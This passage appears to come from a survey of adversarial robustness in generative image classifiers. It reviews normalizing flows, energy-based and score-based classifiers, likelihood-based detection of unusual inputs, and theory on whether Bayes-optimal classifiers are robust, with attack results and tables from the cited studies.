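The inner ball holds only 0.55% of the data, so errors there hardly affect the KL divergence or the test accuracy. But almost every point of the shell is within 0.01 of the ball. In high dimensions, expanding a region by a tiny distance can increase its share of the probability from negligible to very large. Fetaya and colleagues showed that, for any limits on the divergence, the size of the change to the input and the model's doubt about its wrong answer, such an example exists in high enough dimensions.

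The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that models of photographs fail in this way. It also does not apply to a classifier that uses the exact data distribution, which would label points on both sides of the boundary correctly in this example.

### Attacks on the classifier and the detector

To test how actual flows behave, Fetaya and colleagues attacked the reweighted and split classifiers with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and the Boundary Attack, first ignoring the detector and then targeting it as well. They allowed an L2 distance of up to 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit averages less than one brightness level per pixel value.

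To target the detector, they added a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack for negative log-likelihoods above the detection threshold, similar to the penalty that had evaded the density score. For the Boundary Attack, they treated rejection as an eleventh class. This attack usually starts from random noise, which the detector always rejects, so they started it from a real image of the class that the attacker wanted.

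The table gives the results for the reweighted models. An attack counts as undetected only if it also fools the classifier.

| Attack | MNIST: fooled the classifier | MNIST: also undetected | CIFAR-10: fooled the classifier | CIFAR-10: also undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, detector ignored | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, detector targeted | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Boundary, detector ignored | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
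| Boundary, detector targeted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

For the split models, the shares of undetected successes were within seven percentage points of these.

On CIFAR-10, the modified Boundary Attack always succeeded without being detected, even though the detector was strict enough to reject a fifth of normal images. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded only 6% of the time. It uses gradients and the Boundary Attack does not, and Athalye and colleagues list worse results from an attack with gradient access as a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues had tested deep Bayes with the Carlini-Wagner attack but not the Boundary Attack, and Fetaya and colleagues noted that their own model looked similarly robust under Carlini-Wagner.

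The modified Boundary Attack's 0% success rate on MNIST is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The ordinary Boundary Attack, which does not take the detector into account, still evaded it 43% of the time, and the modified Carlini-Wagner attack did so 17% of the time. Undetected adversarial digits therefore exist within the budget, but the modified Boundary Attack failed to find them because it could not move from one digit to another without being detected. The flow was also much less robust on MNIST than ABS, which Fetaya and colleagues cited as proof that a generative classifier can be robust on digits.

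### Blending images and adding backgrounds

The Boundary Attack moves along the line between two images, so Fetaya and colleagues examined that line directly. They took pairs of correctly classified images from different classes and blended them:

x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

for 100 values of α between 0 and 1. A good model of the data should reject the blends in the middle, which look like two images printed on top of each other.

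On MNIST, the likelihood of blends between two real images of different classes fell with distance from the real images, and the probabilities of both classes dropped quickly. The detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images, and the classifier moved smoothly from one class to the other. The detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs.

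Nalisnick and colleagues' findings about variance suggest why. The average of two unrelated photographs has about half the variance of either, so it has low contrast, and these models assign higher likelihood to low-contrast images. Blended digits, however, have grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in colour, resolution and classification difficulty, but Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the important difference was how much of the variation in the images is unrelated to the class. The average 3 predicts most of the pixels in an MNIST image of a 3, but knowing that a CIFAR-10 image shows a cat leaves the cat's position, pose and surroundings unknown.

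To isolate this factor, they built BG-MNIST by replacing the black background of each digit with a random greyscale CIFAR-10 image, blurred by different amounts. The digit's pixels still determine the label, so classification should be about as easy as before, but the background makes the image much harder to model.

| Data | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| BG-MNIST, strong blur | 99% | 1.67 |
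| BG-MNIST, slight blur | 99% | 3.30 |
| BG-MNIST, no blur | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the reweighted model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, and its samples showed recognisable digits. But in the interpolation test it behaved like the CIFAR-10 models. Blends of two images had high likelihood, and the transitions between classes were smooth. Classifying accurately and learning the digits were therefore not enough to make the likelihood useful for detection. Fetaya and colleagues did not run the attacks on this data set, so the result shows that the weakness the Boundary Attack exploited on CIFAR-10 is also present here, but not how often an attack would succeed.

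### Training objective, architecture and data geometry

The poor accuracy comes mainly from the maximum likelihood objective, which puts little weight on separating the classes. Giving the label more weight raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.8% to over 83% with the same data and the same kind of network, so the flow was able to separate them.

The counterexample depends instead on geometry. Nearly half of the data lies very close to a region that contains almost none, and a model can be wrong there with almost no increase in KL divergence. Weighting the label differently would reduce the error only if the training data contained enough points from that region. Fetaya and colleagues acknowledged that the construction depends on the data and not on how the model learns, and left open whether real vulnerability comes from the model or from the data.

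Both the data and the objective contribute to the failures of detection. The data matter, since blurred and unblurred backgrounds gave very different results under the same objective. The objective matters because it rewards a model for accuracy on whatever takes the most bits to describe, which in a photograph is mostly texture and background. Fetaya and colleagues called this a problem inherent to the likelihood objective, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues had emphasised the variance of the data.

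Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, made the contribution of the data explicit. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Training cannot change H(Q), and simple images have low entropy. Suppose house numbers have 4,000 bits less entropy than CIFAR-10 images, and the model fits them 700 bits worse than it fits CIFAR-10. They still come out 3,300 bits ahead. This can happen even with a perfect model of CIFAR-10, provided that it gives house numbers some probability. If the two kinds of image did not overlap at all, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accepted that poor fit may also be part of the explanation.

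Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, disputed the emphasis on the objective. Each layer of a typical flow predicts half of the pixels from the other half, often in a checkerboard pattern, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture, so a flow trained only on clothing predicts the missing pixels of a digit just as well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows can separate two data sets when trained explicitly to do so, but ordinary training does not lead them to do this. Detection improved when they narrowed the networks inside the layers or trained the flow on high-level features instead of pixels. Architecture therefore affects how badly detection fails, although VAEs and PixelCNN, which are built differently, failed on the same pairs of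 data sets.

A density threshold also has a flaw that no training can remove. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that an invertible change in how images are represented can change which ones have high density without losing any information. A suitable change can make the density uniform, so that every image scores the same, or even reverse the ranking. Classification is unaffected because the change multiplies p(x|y) by the same factor for every class, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule. Methods that compare two likelihoods of the same image, for instance under the main model and a general model of images, avoid the problem for the same reason. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed that the entropy term also cancels in these comparisons.

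Researchers still disagree about which explanation matters most. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists the competing explanations and treats likelihood as an unreliable sign of unfamiliar data. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, where its AUC for detecting SVHN is below 10%, much worse than guessing. Adding faint random noise to the SVHN images raised the AUC to almost 100%, because noise increases entropy. A real detector does not know which images to alter, so Kim and Yoon use a pretrained network to judge how closely each image resembles the training set, and add more noise to those that resemble it less. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The flow's likelihood therefore measured how much noise it received, and the pretrained network supplied the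 information about content. Against an attacker, such a detector would depend on features like those Tramèr and colleagues matched to defeat deep Bayes.

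## 2020–2021: More accurate generative classifiers on natural images

Fetaya and colleagues' flows classified CIFAR-10 less accurately than ordinary networks, so they might have lacked robustness only because they were too weak. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups built more accurate generative classifiers. Some added a classification loss like that of an ordinary network, which raised accuracy but made it harder to tell whether any benefit came from the generative model. The most accurate generative classifier on CIFAR-10, a score-based model, had no such loss, and a standard attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

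### Weighting the label in invertible networks

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, used a flow with one Gaussian per class, as Fetaya and colleagues had. Their loss is

L = −E[log q(x)] − β · E[log q(y|x)]

where q is the model's distribution. The first term rewards an accurate model of the images and ignores their labels. The second is the usual classification loss. With β = 1 the two add up to −log q(x, y), which is plain maximum likelihood.

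They derived this loss from the information bottleneck, which limits how much information a code carries about the image while keeping its information about the label. A flow's code determines the image exactly, so they added noise smaller than one brightness level to make the information about the image finite. Because the noise is so small, the bottleneck discards very little, unlike the one in DBX. In practice the method reweights the label, much as Fetaya and colleagues had done.

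| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| Label term weighted about 3,000 times | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 93.5% | – |

Maximum likelihood training pulls each image's code towards the Gaussian for its own class but does not push it away from the others, so the Gaussians tend to collapse together. The label term pushes them apart and accounts for nearly all the accuracy. Ardizzone and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

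In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) applied the same loss to ImageNet, using a network laid out like a ResNet-50. The loss averages the likelihood term over an image's 150,528 pixel values, so even at β = 1 the label has about 150,000 times the weight it would have under maximum likelihood. At that setting the model reached 67.3% accuracy and 4.34 bits per dimension. Raising β to 32 increased accuracy to 76.2%, close to the ResNet-50's 77.4%, but worsened the likelihood to 22.68 bits per dimension. A flow trained without labels reached 2.59 bits per dimension.

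The generative classifier was no better than the ResNet-50 on images degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather or compression. Its best mean corruption error was 83.1, compared with 78.2 for the ResNet-50 (lower is better).

Mackowiak and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, aiming for a chosen wrong label, and found that it needed perturbations roughly twice as large against their classifier as against the ResNet-50. In a second version of the attack they added a penalty for being detected, as Carlini and Wagner had done against earlier detectors, and the likelihood-based detector still caught some of the adversarial images. They concluded that the immunity others had reported on simpler data did not carry over to ImageNet, and they were not proposing a defence.

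The factor of two may also overstate the difference, since a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same kind of penalty had been far weaker than the Boundary Attack against Fetaya and colleagues' flows on CIFAR-10. The invertible network and the ResNet-50 have different architectures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of generative training.

### Joint energy-based models

Instead of making a generative model classify, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, turned an ordinary classifier into a generative model. Softmax gives the same class probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) uses this spare freedom to represent how probable the image is:

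p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Here f(x)[y] is the logit for class y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it cancels when the first line is divided by the second, which leaves the ordinary softmax. For example, an image with logits of 2 and 0 has class probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so does an image with logits of 12 and 10. But under JEM, the second image is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable than the first.

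JEM's training maximises log p(x) + log p(y|x). The second term is the usual classification objective. For the first, training generates images by starting from noise or an earlier sample and taking small steps that raise p(x), adding a little random noise at each step. It then adjusts the weights to make real images more probable and the generated ones less probable. Training was unstable and regularly diverged.

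On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same network without the generative part. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained it on log p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. As with the invertible networks, JEM's accuracy came from the classification loss.

JEM's generative training may well have improved its robustness. Grathwohl and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, since both change an input by gradient steps and then train the network to respond to it less strongly. JEM can also purify an input at test time by running a few of the same sampling steps on it before classifying it. Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 such steps.

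Their adaptive attack ran PGD for 40 steps from 20 random starts, taking gradients through the sampling steps and averaging them over several runs, as in EOT. JEM was more robust than the ordinary network in both L2 and L∞, even without sampling steps, and more steps made it more robust. For many perturbation budgets it was still less robust than networks adversarially trained against the norm used in the attack, but JEM had not been adversarially trained against either norm. The Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack did worse than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

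The attacks took a lot of compute, so Grathwohl and colleagues attacked only 300 images, and a measured accuracy near 50% could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. They averaged gradients over five runs because ten took too long with ten sampling steps, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had needed 100 draws per gradient to break deep Bayes. They checked that five runs were enough only for the version of JEM with one sampling step, so the ten-step version, which looked most robust, was tested least thoroughly.

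JEM also left the detection problem unsolved. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for Glow, but an ordinary classifier reached 0.93 using its top-class probability as the score. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) still describes energy-based training in terms of the off-manifold conjecture, in which the model should assign high energy to low-density regions, such as those containing adversarial samples.

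### Searching for the closest copy

Other researchers kept ABS's search for the best copy of the input that each class's generator can produce. Ju and Wagner introduced E-ABS in 2020 to extend ABS beyond MNIST. Ju's Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes two obstacles to this extension.

The first problem is that a generator that is too powerful can produce images outside its training distribution. If the generator for 3 can also copy an 8, the distances that ABS compares no longer separate the two digits. The second problem is how to measure similarity, which the thesis calls critical for complex images such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

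The thesis reports that a remedy for the first problem, combined with other extensions, took generative classifiers from digits to structured colour images, and that a new similarity measure significantly improved them on complex images. Its last method applies randomised smoothing to discriminative networks, classifying many noisy copies of an input and combining the results. This method improved the robustness of unprotected networks, but its gains do not come from a separate generative model alone.

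Another approach replaces ABS's ten VAEs with a single generator that takes the class as an input. *Image Decomposition and Classification Through a Generative Model* (Yao, Regan and colleagues, 2019) did this with a VAE. Its accuracy on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, fell from 87.1% to 24.6% under a one-step gradient attack at ε = 0.3. The paper left tests against PGD and on CIFAR-10 for later work.

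Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a generative adversarial network trained only on unaltered images. For each class c, their method searches for the code z that minimises

‖G(z, c) − x‖₂ − β log P(z)

where G is the generator, P(z) is the probability of the code, and β here weights the code term. The classifier picks the class with the lowest result. It runs 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts, or 20,000 steps per image for ten classes.

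| Accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.5% | 84.5% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 86.4% | 41.8% |
| PGD | 85.8% | 36.9% |
| Adversarial training, under PGD | 92.0% | 71.7% |

The method reached these figures without a classification loss or adversarial training, so any robustness comes from the generator and the search. Alirezaei and Tasdizen argue that it does not mask gradients, because the input appears directly in the distance and always gives the attacker a usable direction. Transfer attacks on MNIST also did less damage than white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are useful to the attacker.

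The MNIST result is hard to reconcile with ABS, which also compares an image with generated copies by L2 distance. ABS without binarisation kept only 8% accuracy at the same L∞ budget, under a much larger set of attacks. Iterating FGSM also helped the attacker far more against ABS than it did here, where accuracy was less than one percentage point lower under PGD than under FGSM. PGD may have stalled because each search starts from random codes, which adds noise to the gradient. Testing with the Boundary Attack and with gradients averaged over many searches would help settle this.

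### Likelihoods from score-based models

A score-based model, also called a diffusion model, learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. A stochastic differential equation describes that process:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is a fixed drift, g(t) sets how fast noise enters at time t, and w is random motion. At the final time T, almost nothing remains of the image, and the distribution is a simple Gaussian. A network s(x, t) learns to estimate the score, ∇ₓ log p_t(x), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. In effect, it learns to remove a little noise.

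The same sequence of distributions also follows from an ordinary differential equation with no randomness:

dx/dt = f̃(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

This equation carries each image along a fixed path to a single noise code, and running it backwards recovers the image. It works like a normalizing flow with infinitely many tiny layers, so it also gives a likelihood:

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f̃(x(t), t) dt

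The divergence ∇·f̃ measures how fast the path spreads neighbouring points, and its integral replaces the log-determinant of an ordinary flow. Suppose the data are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the path doubles every distance to reach a standard Gaussian. The integral is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the data's density at the centre is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, as expected for data twice as concentrated as the Gaussian.

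Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, turned this model into a classifier. Using a separate model for each class, as in ABS, proved unstable and led to overfitting, since each model was trained on only a tenth of the data. They instead used a single network with the class label as an extra input. To classify an image, they solve the equation once for each class and choose the class with the highest likelihood.

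The classifier from Zimmermann and colleagues reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 3.11 bits per dimension, while a comparable discriminative network reached 95.42%. They trained it for likelihood without adding a classification loss, so its accuracy came from generative modelling. The conflict between likelihood and accuracy that Fetaya and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable. But a good likelihood alone does not explain the accuracy, because PixelCNN++ had a slightly better likelihood and still misclassified most images.

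### Corruptions, attacks and blended images

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the score-based classifier was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. The advantage came from noisy images, which the model's training as a denoiser had prepared it for. On the corruptions other than the three kinds of noise, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network 80.2%. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their model on only a tenth of the corrupted images because of the computation involved. Discriminative networks trained with stronger data augmentation scored 89% to 92% over all corruptions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) later reported state-of-the-art results for generative classifiers on a different kind of shift, where training data contain misleading correlations.

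Zimmermann and colleagues tested adversarial robustness by running PGD on the classifier's cross-entropy loss with exact access to the model. The likelihood contains a derivative of the network, so its gradient requires second derivatives. They checked their gradients against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU, which limited the test to 216 images.

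The attack fooled the classifier on all 216 images, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5, so the true robust accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 1.4%. The most robust network listed for comparison kept more than 66% accuracy under both norms. Unlike the results for JEM and generator inversion, this one does not depend on whether the attack was strong enough, because the attack succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that credited diffusion-based models with adversarial robustness, and cite the contrast as a reason to insist on gradient-based attacks wherever they are feasible. After 2023, other researchers made the robustness claim again for new diffusion classifiers.

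The failure also weakens one explanation for the earlier results, that flows give blended images too high a likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and their model gave the blends a lower likelihood than the originals. The model was still completely vulnerable, so high likelihood on blended images cannot explain its vulnerability.

They suggested two other reasons why robustness on MNIST did not transfer. First, ABS relies on Euclidean distance, which is a useful measure of similarity between digits but agrees poorly with human perception of photographs. The certificate for ABS also depends on this distance, and score-based models have no comparable limit on their behaviour near a training image. Second, a robust generative classifier may need a code with few dimensions, a hypothesis from earlier work on deep generative defences. ABS describes a digit with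 eight numbers, whereas the score-based model's code has 3,072, as many as the image itself.

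## 2019–2021: Whether a perfect generative model would be robust

The score-based classifier modelled CIFAR-10 well and classified it accurately, but PGD still defeated it completely. A better model might be more robust. If p(x|y) were known exactly, Bayes' rule would give the most accurate classifier possible, the Bayes-optimal classifier. The ball-and-annulus counterexample doesn't show whether this classifier would be robust, because its model was only nearly perfect. Other examples show that the Bayes-optimal classifier can be robust or extremely fragile, depending on the data.

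### Many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple distribution on which the best classifier is fragile. A version of it has 10,000 features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of every feature is +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. A single feature identifies the class only 50.8% of the time, but the exact likelihoods combine all of them:

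log [ p(x|+) / p(x|−) ] = 0.04 · Σᵢ xᵢ

For an input from the positive class, the sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. It is above zero 97.7% of the time, which is the accuracy of the exact generative classifier. An attacker can subtract 0.04 from every feature, which is 4% of each feature's standard deviation. This moves the mean of the sum to −200 and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

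The altered inputs follow exactly the distribution of the other class, so a detector that used the true likelihoods would not flag them as unusual. No other classifier could use these features robustly either. If the attacker moves every feature by only 0.02 towards the other class, both classes have a mean of zero, and any rule does no better than chance.

Tsipras and colleagues also included one strong feature, which equals +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The strong feature gives the Bayes-optimal classifier 2.9 nats of evidence and the weak features together give it about 8, so it usually follows the weak features when they conflict with the strong one.

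| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All features (Bayes-optimal) | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this trade-off once the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 1% error must predict against it on at least four-fifths of those. An attacker can make the weak features contradict the strong one in the same way on the other 95%, where predicting against the strong feature is a mistake. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the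 data distribution itself.

### Non-robust features in real images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs also contain many predictive but fragile signals. The paper defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if its correlation with the label, E[y · f(x)], is positive. A feature is robust if that correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Each weak feature above is an example, because its correlation falls from 0.02 to −0.02 under attack.

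Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by always moving to the next class in the list.
3. Change the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 to make the network predict the new label.
4. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

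Almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The new network still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly after training on random labels, and 43.7% after training on shifted ones, where guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The shifted labels are the stricter test, because whatever people recognise in an image is consistently paired with the wrong class. When Ilyas and colleagues built that data set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, test accuracy was only 5.8%.

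They also tried to remove the non-robust features. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations as on the training image being replaced. Changing the data alone recovered part of the robustness. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary training on the original data and 70.9% after adversarial training.

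In a 2019 reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment to faint robust features that had leaked into the perturbations. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) collected the replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the test for leakage found none in the shifted-label data. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network that generalised from unaltered images with wrong labels, and treated the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Good test accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what the perturbations contain than it first seemed.

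Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and claimed only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. The question is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful outside the supervised setting in which Ilyas and colleagues found them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

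If real images do contain non-robust features, an exact p(x|y) must include them, since it describes everything that distinguishes the classes. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this case for two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The exact generative classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose feature A has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and feature B has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They separate the classes equally well, but B gets ten times the weight. Using both features gives 99.8% accuracy, but an average input lies only 0.2 from the decision boundary. Using A alone gives 97.7% accuracy and increases that distance to 1.

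Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood under attack keeps the true means but inflates the variances, by a larger proportion for narrow features such as B. The robust generative classifier is therefore a worse model of the data by design. This result holds for a slightly simplified attacker.

### When the optimal classifier is robust

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) examines which distributions make the Bayes-optimal classifier robust. In the simplest case, both classes are Gaussians with the same spread σ in every direction, and the distance D between their means is much larger than σ. The boundary lies halfway between the means, so almost every point must move an L2 distance of about D/2 to cross it, however many dimensions there are.

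The 10,000 weak features roughly fit this description, with D = 4 and σ = 1. An average input is an L2 distance of 2 from the boundary, but changing each feature by 0.04 can move the input a distance of 4, so the same classifier is fragile in L∞. A distance of 2 is also small compared with the random variation in each input, which has a length of about 100. By a formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), no other rule would do better here against L2 attacks with a budget below 2, so the fragility comes entirely from the data.

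Their condition for more realistic images uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which represents a class as many flat Gaussian patches. Each patch is wide in a few directions and has a small spread σ in all the others. If σ and the widths of the patches are the same for both classes, then as σ shrinks, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest patch. If the patches of different classes are at least D apart, almost every point is safe from perturbations up to D/2, by the same argument as in the certificate for ABS.

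Asymmetry between the classes removes this protection. Suppose that in one direction class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class 2 has a standard deviation of 1, both with mean zero, and that the classes are otherwise identical. The two densities are equal at a distance of 0.03 from the centre. A class 1 point that moves past this distance is more likely under class 2, even though 0.03 is negligible compared with class 2's standard deviation. Its log-likelihood under class 1 has fallen by only 4.6 nats, which is too little to detect in an image. The narrower class 1 is, the closer the boundary lies. If every Gaussian in each class has a counterpart of this kind in the other, almost every point is arbitrarily close to the boundary. Richardson and Weiss concluded that models such as ABS can be arbitrarily vulnerable even with the true generative model.

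### Image data sets with a known optimum

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Richardson and Weiss made data sets with a known distribution. They trained one MFA model per class on real images, then drew new training and test images from those models. Because the models had generated the images, comparing the models' likelihoods was the optimal way to classify them. Richardson and Weiss made twelve two-class tasks, such as smiling versus not smiling, from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and three from pairs of MNIST digits. The samples were somewhat blurred but recognisable.

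In the symmetric version, every patch had the same small spread of 0.01 off its surface. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one broad component with a spread of 0.5. Richardson and Weiss set no limit on the size of the attack and measured the average L2 change that fooled the classifier. When the optimal classifier was telling male from female faces, the average was 3.3 on symmetric data and 0.9 on asymmetric data. For the digits 0 and 6, it was 3.0 and 0.5. Face changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly altered the face.

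They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric images, for which the optimal classifier was robust. A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between classes. A linear SVM's boundary is flat, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which uses distances to training examples, allows a curved one.

| Average L2 change needed | Optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
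|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNNs classified 98% to 100% of normal images correctly but were less robust than the optimal classifier on all 15 tasks. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, nor did training them on up to a million images. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, produced a robust CNN at only one setting, and that CNN was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

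The RBF SVM result is less certain. An attack without a size limit should always succeed, but on the eyeglasses task it failed on 22% of the images, even though the SVM had classified all the images correctly. Athalye and colleagues listed such failures as a sign of a weak attack. Richardson and Weiss also averaged only over successful attacks, though they repeated some experiments with the Carlini-Wagner attack and got similar results. The attacks on the CNN succeeded, so that result doesn't have this weakness.

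The same ranking appeared on real CelebA images and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The optimum is unknown for both datasets. On CIFAR-10 the RBF SVM was about 7% less accurate than the CNN, so it may have gained part of its robustness by giving up accuracy.

### Vulnerability from the data or from training

Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to the data, because ordinary training on filtered images gave a more robust network. Richardson and Weiss found that CNNs became vulnerable even when nothing in the data required it. These findings are compatible, because a data set can contain fragile features and training can also produce a fragile rule when a robust one is available. Ilyas and colleagues themselves gave a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists but standard training finds a different one.

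Later theory supports the view that training causes the fragility, at least for small networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks, for which gradient training tends towards a solution with the largest margin in weight space. Under its assumptions about the data, every such solution is fragile, although robust networks exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data in well-separated clusters, where the trained networks also generalise well. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), gradient descent tends to average the features of different clusters in a class, which produces a classifier that is accurate but easy to attack.

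Generative classifiers avoid this bias only if they learn the right distribution. They are still vulnerable to fragile features in the data, and a more accurate likelihood gives those features their full weight under Bayes' rule.

### The objection from human vision

People classify the same photographs and don't notice the changes that fool networks, so an accurate and robust rule seems to exist. A better-chosen generative model might find it.

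Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. In their example, a person would resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Human robustness would then show that a good robust rule exists, but not that the most accurate rule is robust.

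People are not perfectly robust either. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust model had misclassified. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the images they saw. The study classed 727 of the images as invalid, so some attacks within the budget had damaged the picture. These images came from attacks on a robust model, so the results are weak evidence of how people handle the fainter changes that fool ordinary networks.

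Whether a Bayes classifier has adversarial examples also depends on how they are defined. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that it has none if the data cover the whole input space. Its definition compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input, and an optimal classifier agrees with that label everywhere. By this standard, the shifted inputs in the weak-feature example have changed class. Robust accuracy instead uses the original label, which is reasonable for images because people still see the original object.

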